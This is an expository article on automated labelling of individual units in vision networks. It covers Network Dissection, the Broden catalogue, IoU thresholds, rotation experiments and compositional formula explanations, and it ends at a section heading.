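# Automated interpretation of individual units in large multi-task vision networks

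## Units, tasks and the hand labelling that automation replaced

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes something from it, such as the name of the object in the picture, the outline of every object, or the answer to a question. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those in the layer before it, and training adjusts the weights used in these computations until the output is right often enough. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should represent, yet researchers keep finding single variables inside trained networks that track things people have words for, like snow, table lamps or bicycle wheels. Interpreting such a variable means finding out what it tracks and what the network does with it. A small network has a thousand or so of these variables and a large one has hundreds of thousands, so researchers have handed much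 of this work to programs.

### Units and activation maps

Researchers call one such hidden variable a unit. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, a unit is one channel of a layer. Each channel has a filter, a small grid of learned weights, which the network applies at every position of the layer's input. This produces a grid of values, one per location, called the unit's activation map for that image. A high value means that the filter's learned pattern is present around that location. The maps get coarser with depth. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the first convolutional layer has 96 units with 55 by 55 maps, and the fifth has 256 units with 13 by 13 maps.

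A vision transformer, the newer design, cuts the image into square patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch through a stack of blocks. Every block has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a feed-forward layer, which treats each patch separately. The feed-forward layer widens the list, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the list again. In ViT-B/16, a standard model with 12 blocks, a patch has 768 numbers nearly everywhere but 3,072 at the wide point, as Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) explain in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*. Those 3,072 are the units, which makes 36,864 for the whole model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, define a transformer's neurons almost identically, as the outputs of the first linear layer in each feed-forward network. (Ghiasi and colleagues read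 the values one step later, after the nonlinear function.)

Some evidence supports studying units at the wide point of the feed-forward step rather than elsewhere. Ghiasi and colleagues synthesised images to maximise chosen variables. Images for feed-forward units showed recognisable textures and objects, but those for variables in the attention step showed high-frequency patterns that nobody could interpret. The researchers suspect that the 768 numbers in the attention step have to represent too many concepts at once.

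A transformer unit also has an activation map, made by collecting its value from every patch. Ghiasi and colleagues show such a map for a unit in the fifth block. The image they synthesised for this unit looks like gravel, and the photograph that activates it most in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, shows a lizard on a pebbly road. In the activation map, the road patches are bright and the lizard patches are dark. The architecture does not guarantee this, since attention lets every patch influence every other from the first block on. The effect mostly disappears in the last block, where a unit that responds to shopping carts is about equally active across the whole image. Any method that depends on where a unit is active will therefore get little information from that block.

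Some researchers use "unit" more broadly. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say a unit can be any single number that a network computes from its input, including a weighted sum of many neurons. This includes the directions in a layer's activations that a sparse autoencoder learns, which usually aren't single neurons. Most labelling methods began with the narrow sense of one channel or one neuron.

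### What a unit responds to and what the network uses it for

A unit's selectivity describes which inputs activate it and which don't. Most labels describe only this, and don't cover whether later layers use the activation. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a label as a readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so the label "snow" predicts that the unit will be strongly active on pictures with snow and weakly active on others. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit that is active on trees, which might play a causal part in how the network handles trees or might only be spuriously correlated with them.

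The usual way to test whether a network uses a unit is ablation, which means switching the unit off or replacing its value and measuring how the network's performance changes. Bau and colleagues set the unit's output to zero without retraining the network, because retraining can restore accuracy even after many units are removed. They also measure the effect on each class. When they removed units one at a time from a scene classifier, the four whose removal most impaired recognition of ski resorts were units that respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

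The value at which a unit is fixed during ablation affects how much performance drops. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing a unit at its average activation hurt performance more than fixing it at zero, and they used zero from then on.

The same study shows how far selectivity and use can come apart. Morcos and colleagues computed each unit's average activity for every class in the test set. With μ_max for the highest of these averages and μ_rest for the mean activity over all other classes, their index is

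selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit equally active for all classes scores 0 on the selectivity index, and a unit active for only one class scores 1. The researchers then ablated units and compared the damage with their scores. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less, if anything. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, close to zero.

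Labels can still be useful guides to function despite this result. The index measures selectivity for the network's output classes, not for features such as snow or wheels, and Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for such features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also notes, in its review of this work, that ablating one unit at a time can miss the importance of redundant units. If two units carry the same information, removing either one changes little, even though the network depends on the pair. A small drop in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a unit, though a large drop is good evidence that it does.

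### Two meanings of "many tasks"

Researchers who compare units across many tasks may study either a single-task collection, which is a set of separate networks that each learned a different task, or a multi-task network, in which the same units serve several tasks.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which automated unit labelling, examined a collection of networks that had no units in common. Some classified objects and others classified scenes. Ten more learned without human labels, for instance by colouring greyscale images, solving puzzles made from image pieces or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame.

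Each trained network in Bau and colleagues' study had a single training task. The press account, *Peering into neural networks* (Hardesty, 2017), is easy to misread on this point because it describes "four types of neural networks trained to perform more than 20 tasks", which sounds like a few networks that each perform many tasks. The four types are architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet), and "more than 20" seems to be the number of networks. Bau and colleagues list 23 trained networks but only 14 different training tasks or datasets, because several architectures were trained on the same data.

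The oldest of several ways to share units between tasks is to give one network a separate output layer for each task. Misra, Shrivastava and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-stitch Networks for Multi-task Learning*, built a range of two-task versions of AlexNet, from one that shares everything up to the last layer to two entirely separate networks. The versions in between split at some layer, and only the units below the split can serve both tasks. The best place to split depended on the tasks. For marking out object regions and estimating which way surfaces face, it was the fourth convolutional layer. For finding objects and naming their attributes, one task did best with a split at the second convolutional layer and the other with a split at the sixth layer. Misra and colleagues then ran two networks side by side and mixed their activation maps at several layers with learned weights, so that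 training determined how much the tasks shared at each of those layers.

A more recent arrangement starts from a general-purpose encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers without being designed for a particular task. Engineers freeze it and train a small readout for each task on top. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a transformer of 6.7 billion parameters. One linear layer classifies the image from the encoder's summary of it, and another divides the image into regions using the encoder's output for each patch. Both layers can use the same pass through the encoder. The encoder's units formed before anyone attached these tasks, so if a task depends on a particular unit, its readout learned to use a unit that already existed.

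Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, need no extra layers because the user's instruction sets the task. The same weights and output layer handle a request to count the cars and a request to read the street sign, and only measurement can show whether the two requests use the same units.

The kind of network limits what a study can find. Researchers can use a collection of single-task networks to test whether training on scenes produces more units for objects than training on objects does. Testing whether two tasks rely on the same unit requires a multi-task network, because separate networks share no units. Each ablation in a multi-task network gives a separate result for every task.

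### Labelling units by hand

Before Network Dissection, people labelled units by hand. The fullest example is a 2015 conference paper by Zhou and colleagues, who compared two networks with the same AlexNet architecture. One had learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object categories. The other had learned, without any object labels, to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places database into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery.

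For each unit, Zhou and colleagues found the images, out of about 200,000, that activated it most. To find which part of each image was responsible, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with an 11-by-11-pixel patch covered at a different position, and ran them all through the network. A patch mattered if covering it changed the unit's activation a lot. They averaged the results over the top images to get the size of the region the unit responds to, which was much smaller than the architecture allows. In the last pooling layer, which condenses the output of the fifth convolutional layer, a unit could in principle draw on a square 195 pixels wide, but in the scene network the effective width was about 72. They used these regions to cut out the relevant part of each image.

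Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the cut-outs. A worker saw the top 60 for one unit, named what they had in common in a word or short phrase, marked the images that did not fit, and put the concept into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. There was no list of allowed words. As a check, Zhou and colleagues added three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could not submit until they had marked these as misfits.

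Each unit's score was the share of images that fitted its name. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Early layers had mostly units for lines and colours, while later layers had more for objects and scenes. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings and 6 to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. The objects found in that layer correlated more strongly with the objects that help to tell scenes apart (0.84) than with the objects that are common in the pictures (0.54). This was surprising for a network trained only on scene labels, and it gave later researchers a reason to keep studying single units.

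The scores deserve some caution because they rest only on images that activated the unit strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats but to no other animal. All of its top images fit both "pet" and "animal", so the broader word scores just as well, even though the unit does not respond to bears or flamingos.

Many units also had no good name. In the same pooling layer of the scene network, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. Some of these may respond to textures or parts. Antonio Torralba, a senior author of the study, said in the MIT News article *Object recognition for free* that such units either detect objects badly "or we just don't know what they are doing".

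A unit can be hard to name because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit in the network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether a subtle common feature could explain this and concluded that it could not, because the unit responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. Other architectures also have polysemantic units. *PURE* (2024) describes one that responds to hairy dogs and mazes, and *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that responds to donuts and carrots. The likely cause, according to Olah and colleagues, is that a layer represents more features than it has units, so features spread over several units and overlap. Any method that gives each unit one short name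 will mislabel polysemantic units. Under the 2015 procedure, if a unit's top images divided evenly between two themes, about half of them would be marked as misfits. The unit would then fall below the 75% threshold and look the same as a unit with no theme.

Hand labelling ended, though, because it took too much work. The five convolutional layers of AlexNet have 1,376 units between them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes how the full set of human labels for the scene network was made. Three people wrote a phrase for every unit and rated their confidence, and further raters then judged whether the chosen phrase was valid. They found it valid for 882 of the units, or 64%. At 60 images per unit, the writing stage alone comes to about 248,000 image views for one small network. The final stage of ResNet-152 (2015) outputs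 2,048 channels, more than all of AlexNet's convolutional layers together, and roughly 150 layers come before it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues say that human evaluation does not scale to networks such as ResNet, and Hardesty reports that labelling any one of the larger networks in the 2017 study by the old method would have been "cost-prohibitive". Encoders have since become much larger. DINOv3 has 40 blocks with 8,192 feed-forward units each, or 327,680 in all, and even with only one worker per unit, labelling them at 60 images each would take nearly 20 million image views.

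Free wording also made networks harder to compare. Two workers may write "lamp" and "light" for the same thing, so Zhou and colleagues had to match their phrases to a standard list of objects by hand before they could count anything. Network Dissection avoids both problems by using a fixed catalogue of concepts that people have already marked in the images, so a program can work out which concept fits each unit best.

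## Network Dissection: scoring every unit against a catalogue of concepts

Bau and colleagues treated each unit as a crude segmentation program, which is software that marks the pixels in a photograph that belong to, say, a dog. For each unit, they used the activation map to mark the places where the unit was most active. A computer then measured how well those places matched the regions that people had already outlined by hand for every concept in a catalogue. They labeled each unit with the concept that matched best.

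### The Broden catalogue

The catalogue is a probe dataset called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Scenes came from ADE, objects from ADE and Pascal-Context, parts of objects from ADE and Pascal-Part, materials from OpenSurfaces, and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, according to Zhou, Bau and colleagues' longer account of the method, and contains about 60,000 images, according to *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020).

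To combine the five collections, the researchers merged synonyms so that each concept corresponds to an English word, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They also dropped any concept with fewer than 10 images. One pixel can belong to several concepts. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as cat, leg and black.

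Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. On average, a colour appears in 59,250 images, an object in 491 and a scene in 38, so a unit's match with a scene is based on far fewer images than its match with a colour.

### From activation map to label

The procedure requires no training. A program runs every Broden image x through the network and records the activation map A_k(x) of each unit k. It then pools the values from all locations in all images and finds the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed:

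P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

A unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has a 13 by 13 activation map, so 60,000 images yield about 10 million values. About 50,000 of these exceed the unit's threshold, which is less than one location per image on average. Because each unit has its own threshold, units with large and small activations can be compared fairly.

The activation map is much coarser than the human annotations, so the program enlarges it to their resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between known values with weighted averages of the nearest ones. Pixels of the enlarged map that reach T_k form a binary mask, M_k(x), the region where the unit counts as active. Later steps use only this mask and ignore how strong the activation was at each pixel.

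For each concept c, the annotations supply another mask, L_c(x). The program compares the two by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels, and both sums run over the images. Since the program adds the pixels before dividing, each pair of unit and concept gets one score for the whole dataset. A unit that outlines dogs perfectly in ten images and is active on other things in thousands will score badly for "dog". The sums skip images that have no labels in the concept's category. Otherwise a close-up of fabric, in which nobody had marked objects, would count against every object label.

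Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest score. To rate a whole layer, they count the concepts that have at least one detector and call this number the layer's unique detectors. If ten units have the label "dog" and one has "lamp", the layer has eleven detectors but only two unique detectors. The difference can be large in practice. Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that up to 37 units of a ResNet match "airplane".

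Zhou, Bau and colleagues list several ways these counts can mislead. The number of unique detectors may favour large networks. The method cannot find a unit for a concept that Broden lacks, such as the corner of a room. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to count. The method also misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly. Enlarging the maps can shift them by a few pixels, which reduces the overlap. A unit without a label may therefore still respond to something people could name.

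### How little overlap a detector needs

Suppose a unit's mask covers 200 pixels, a concept covers 300, and they share 20. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 20 = 480 pixels, so the IoU is 20/480, or about 0.042. This is above the 0.04 threshold, so the unit counts as a detector, even though 90% of its mask lies outside the concept and the mask leaves out 93% of the concept's area. With one fewer shared pixel, the IoU would be 19/481, just under 0.04, and the unit would fail.

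Many real labels are about this weak. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) ran Network Dissection on the last layer of ResNet-18, a small member of the ResNet family. The winning concepts had an average IoU of 0.05. On average, only 14% of a unit's active area lay on the concept in its label.

Freiesleben calls the cut-off "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues never explain it. He adds that even the best units they show as examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3.

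Low scores for widespread concepts are partly a product of the threshold, which makes each unit's mask cover roughly 0.5% of all pixels. If a colour covers 12.5% of the pixels, even a unit that is active only on that colour can have an IoU of at most 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, which is the cut-off for a detector. No unit could therefore become a detector for a more common colour. The cut-off is also well above chance. A mask of this size scattered at random over the images would have an expected IoU below about 0.005 for a concept of any size. A score of 0.04 is at least eight times that, so it does indicate a real association, but it doesn't show that the unit responds mainly to the concept, or to most instances of it.

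Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off on different grounds. When they changed it, the number of detectors changed in every network, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same. This is a good defence of using the cut-off to compare networks, which was the main purpose of their study, but it doesn't support the label of a particular unit that barely passed.

Gale and colleagues object to the word "detector". They took the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", from two GoogLeNets and a VGG-16, and recorded how strongly ImageNet photographs activated them. Photographs from ImageNet's three bus categories activated the units more on average, but the units missed many buses and were strongly active on many other pictures. None would have met the standard of the earlier hand-labelling work, which required that 75% of a unit's top images show the same thing. The comparison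 may be slightly unfair, since ImageNet gives each photograph one category, and a unit's response to a bus in the background of a street scene would count as a false alarm. They accept that the dispute is partly about terminology, and suggest that a detector should at least be active on most images of its category, and on more images from that category than from all others.

The activation threshold affects the labels too. Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied it so that between 0.25% and 4% of locations passed. The method missed some objects at stricter thresholds and gave more units general labels, such as colours and textures, at looser ones. At the standard setting of 0.5%, for example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser settings "brown" was the best match for both. The researchers chose 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts. A label from Network Dissection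 therefore describes a unit's strongest responses, and the unit may respond more weakly to many other things.

### Checking the labels with human raters

Bau and colleagues tested whether people would accept the automatic labels, using the AlexNet for which they had a full set of human descriptions. They included only units whose human description other people had judged valid. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images for a unit, with the most activating patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given word or short phrase described most of the patches. The raters did not know whether the phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection.

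| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human labels that raters accepted | Network Dissection labels that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worse than human ones in every layer, and the gap was widest in conv1, the layer closest to the image. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the catalogue, because Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of the conv1 units well. In conv5, the deepest of the five layers, objects and scenes are more common, and Broden has many names for them. Zhou, Bau and colleagues split the conv5 results by type of concept. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels on object units but only 39% on texture units, although they accepted 96% of the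 human labels on the same texture units.

Some of the disagreements are between similar labels. For one unit in conv4, people wrote "windows" and the program assigned "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the program assigned "crosswalk". The program can only use words from a list, so it assigns the closest one available, which may name an object when the unit responds to a simple pattern.

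The percentages also cover only the units that raters evaluated in each layer. Raters accepted 71% of the labels on 194 of the 256 units in conv5, which is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. For conv1, the same calculation gives about 21 of 96 units, or 22%. As in the earlier hand labelling, raters saw only the images that activated a unit most.

### Rotating the units

Labelling single units is worthwhile only if there is something special about them. At each location, the values of conv5's 256 units define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Any other direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions, and the two kinds of set seemed equally coherent. In a network for handwritten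 digits, for instance, one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that units were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

One hypothesis is that most directions in a layer's activation space match nameable concepts, so a "lamp" unit is only one of countless directions that would have earned some label. Bau and colleagues considered another, that nameable directions are rare and training lines them up with individual units. They could distinguish the two by replacing the units with random mixtures of them. Under the first hypothesis, the mixtures should match different concepts but about as many of them, while under the second they should match fewer.

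They ran the test on conv5 of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They drew a random rotation Q, a 256 by 256 matrix that turns the whole space without stretching it, and replaced the layer's output f(x) with Qf(x). Each new variable is a mixture of all 256 units, with weights typically around 1/16 in size. Network Dissection then scored the new variables as if they were units, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The researchers then tried partial rotations, which turn the axes only part of the way to Q, and the number of unique detectors decreased as the rotation grew. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs, and the other on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both, and more steeply in the scene network, which had more of them before rotation.

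A rotation destroys no information. If g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr), which first reverses the rotation, produces exactly the original output from the rotated values r = Qf(x). Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use rotated values. They took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, froze it up to the last pooling layer, and reset and retrained the three layers above. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original values and to 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore perform almost equally well whether or not its concepts line up with single units, so we cannot tell from its accuracy whether they do.

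The earlier study had found no difference, probably because it relied on looking at a few top images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues show a rotated direction whose top images look like a very consistent set of heads, but its IoU with "head" over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

The experiment shows that the units in this layer match Broden's concepts much better than random directions do. Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because each one blends hundreds of possibly unrelated units. A well-chosen combination of a few units could still match a concept better than any single unit, and Bau and colleagues note that concepts often line up with such combinations. Later work on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, compares individual units with learned directions. The experiment also does not test whether the network uses a unit for the concept in its label.

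Another limit is that features may not line up with single units, depending on the layer's design. AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit separately, setting negative values to zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says a layer has a "privileged basis" when something about the architecture, such as this step, encourages features to line up with the layer's units. Without such a step, there may be nothing to encourage this. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of a network with only linear layers. One can rotate the output of its first layer and build the reverse rotation into the next without changing the function the network computes, so a single unit could represent any feature.

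Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tested how much the activation function matters. They proved that an invertible linear change to a ReLU's inputs is equivalent to a linear change to its outputs only if it reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. This excludes general rotations. They then repeated the rotation test on a standard ResNet-50 and on two networks with no activation function on the output of the blocks examined, a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network). Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units only in the standard ResNet-50.

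Godfrey and colleagues also took a small network for CIFAR-10 images, rotated its values before a ReLU, froze everything up to that point and trained the later layers further. The network lost considerably more accuracy than when its units were only reordered and rescaled. The retrained AlexNet of Zhou, Bau and colleagues probably lost less accuracy because its rotation came after the ReLU, where the next layer can reverse it exactly.

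These results support labelling single units in ordinary convolutional layers with a ReLU. *Toy Models of Superposition* also counts the feed-forward units of a transformer as a privileged basis, which is consistent with Ghiasi and colleagues synthesising recognisable images for them. In a layer with no activation function on its output, single units may be no better candidates for labels than other directions.

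### Formulas instead of single words

A single word often describes a unit poorly, even when the unit responds to something coherent. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the unit responds to many kinds of sports grounds, for which the catalogue has no common name. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, solved this by allowing labels to be logical formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU score.

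One of their examples is unit 483, which receives the formula

(water OR river) AND NOT blue

A pixel satisfies the formula if the annotations mark it as water or river and its colour name is not blue. These pixels form a new concept mask, and the program computes its IoU with the unit's mask as before.

There are too many possible formulas to score them all. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts from the ADE part of Broden, and with three ways to attach each further concept (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas with three concepts. They therefore used beam search, keeping only the ten best formulas at each step. The search first scores all the single concepts. It then extends each of the ten best with every other concept in all three ways, which gives about 33,000 new formulas to score. It repeats this until the formulas reach the maximum length and returns the one with the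 highest IoU.

Longer formulas fitted better, with little further gain beyond ten concepts. Across the 512 units of the ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, the mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. For unit 106, the IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. The unit's ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields and railings.

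A higher IoU was almost guaranteed, though, because the search can add another concept whenever that improves the fit, even if the addition means little. La Rosa and colleagues warn that a longer formula can raise the IoU artificially, and they compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on other measures as well. One of these, proposed by Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, is the share of the label's area on which the unit is active. It rose from 15% to 18%, while the share of the unit's active area that the label covers rose only from 14% to 15%. So the formulas are somewhat better descriptions, but most of the area where a typical unit is active still lies outside its label. Mu and Andreas also acknowledge that much behaviour remains unexplained, and suggest noise, errors by the units and concepts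 missing from Broden as possible reasons.

Formulas also make units look more distinct. With single words, 15 units shared the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels occurred once. With formulas of up to three concepts, 97% did. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that units are more specialised than single words suggest. But some of the change must come from the huge number of available formulas. "Sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as different labels, although both describe bathroom fittings.

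Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it may discard a candidate that would have won after another extension. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search that avoids this problem. It calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and drops the partial formula only if that limit is below a score that another formula is certain to achieve. With Broden's concepts, beam search returned a suboptimal formula for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. The scores were hardly affected. In the ResNet units where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal formula.

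A formula's wording can matter more than its IoU score. Beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" for one unit, which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it provides no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but doesn't suggest that the unit ignores them.

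Formulas can list several concepts, so they can also be used to look for polysemantic units. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. Some of the meaningful combinations shared a visual feature that is not obvious from the concepts' names. For example, a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, which Broden does not label.

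The 31% applies only to the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a formula in each. In the weakest range, 93% of the units they sampled received formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returns for an untrained network. Stronger ranges had more specific formulas. They inspected 128 units and counted a unit as polysemantic unless its formulas from all five ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this test. They caution that these judgements are subjective. Including the weakest range also makes the test hard to pass, but the contrast shows how much a label based on the top 0.5% of activations can leave out.

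Mu and Andreas also asked whether units with good formulas help the network. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the images that activated it, then correlated this accuracy with the unit's IoU score. The correlation was 0.31, so the network tended to be more accurate when a well-described unit was active. This doesn't show that those units improve accuracy, since images with clear, familiar objects may be easy to classify and may also activate units that are easy to describe. In a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units with the best formulas in that network responded to superficial cues, such as the word "nobody", which the network wrongly treated as signs of a contradiction.

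They came closer to a causal test by editing images. For several scene categories, they found the units with the largest weights towards that category in the network's final layer and used the units' formulas to plan an edit. A unit for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the category "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue in a picture of one changed the prediction to "grotto", both in this network and in several others. Another unit contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", though only in the network they had examined. These are selected examples, and an edit can affect many units at once. Still, the formulas let the researchers predict mistakes that the network's accuracy alone would not have revealed.

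## Network Dissection applied to networks trained on different tasks

Because Network Dissection labels units automatically, researchers could compare dozens of networks instead of studying one or two. In 2017 and 2018, they used it to examine whether a network's training task determines which concepts its units match.

### The collection

Zhou, Bau and colleagues assembled the larger version of the collection. Its supervised networks, trained on human labels, use five architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161. Each architecture has a version trained to recognise objects in ImageNet and at least one trained to recognise scenes in Places. The scene networks were trained on either Places205, which was also used to train the hand-labelled scene network, or Places365, which has 1.6 million photographs in 365 categories.

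Twelve more networks are self-supervised, meaning that they learned without human labels by solving problems whose answers are already in the data. Five learned from still images by predicting the relative positions of patches, solving jigsaw puzzles, filling in missing regions, colouring grey photographs, or predicting some colour channels from the others. The other seven learned from video. Two of these used the camera's movement, and the rest learned by putting frames in order, tracking objects, tracking patterns that stay constant, picking out object-like regions, or predicting the sound that goes with a frame.

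The researchers also trained a ResNet-18 to caption photographs, together with a second network that turns the ResNet's output into a sentence. The training images came from COCO, a set of everyday photographs with five captions each.

Some comparisons in this collection are better controlled than others. Scene training and object training can be compared within one architecture, and the architectures can be compared on the same training data. The self-supervised networks are all AlexNets or close variants, except the one that tracks constant patterns, which is a VGG. The captioning network is the only ResNet-18, so it can't be compared with another network of the same architecture. Nearly all the comparisons use only the last convolutional layer, where most object detectors appear.

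### Architecture and width

Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper networks seem more interpretable. But the ranking does not follow depth exactly, since DenseNet-161 is deeper than ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16. The last layers also differ in size, and when the researchers divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG-16 came first. They preferred the raw count because it measures how many different concepts a network covers.

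Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give counts for object concepts alone, which show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Network | Trained to recognise | Units in last convolutional layer | Object detectors | Unique object detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | objects (ImageNet) | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | scenes (Places) | 256 | 81 | 40 |
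| ResNet-152 | objects (ImageNet) | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | scenes (Places) | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

ResNet-152 has eight times as many units in this layer as AlexNet. After scene training, it had nearly ten times as many object detectors, but most of the extra detectors had duplicate labels, so they covered only about twice as many different objects.

Bau and colleagues tested width more directly by tripling AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy on scenes fell by only half a percentage point, and many more unique detectors appeared. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that separating more would not help it recognise scenes. They also replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with averaging, so the experiment doesn't isolate width completely. Still, it suggests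 that some of ResNet-152's lead comes from having more units rather than more layers.

### Scenes, objects and self-supervised tasks

Scene training produced more unique detectors than object training. The difference was large in AlexNet, with 40 unique object detectors against 21, but small in ResNet-152, where object training produced more object detectors in total. The most common detectors were for dogs in both networks trained on ImageNet, water in the scene-trained AlexNet, and airplanes in the scene-trained ResNet-152. Bau and colleagues attribute the advantage of scene training to the fact that a scene contains several objects, which a network can use as clues.

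Self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and all had far fewer unique detectors than the supervised networks. MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, published a page of results for each network. Its page for the network that predicts sound, *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, lists every unit, and 37 of the 48 detectors match textures. MIT CSAIL counts 60 detectors covering 16 concepts in one of the two networks that learned from camera movement, and 37 covering 13 in the other. By comparison, an AlexNet trained on Places205 had 99 detectors covering 61 concepts.

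Zhou, Bau and colleagues found many object detectors in the captioning network, which they take as a sign that captions carry information about high-level content. That is plausible, but COCO's photographs are also full of everyday objects, which could explain the detectors too. Without another ResNet-18 for comparison, we can't tell how much the captions contributed.

### Whether units represent what the task requires

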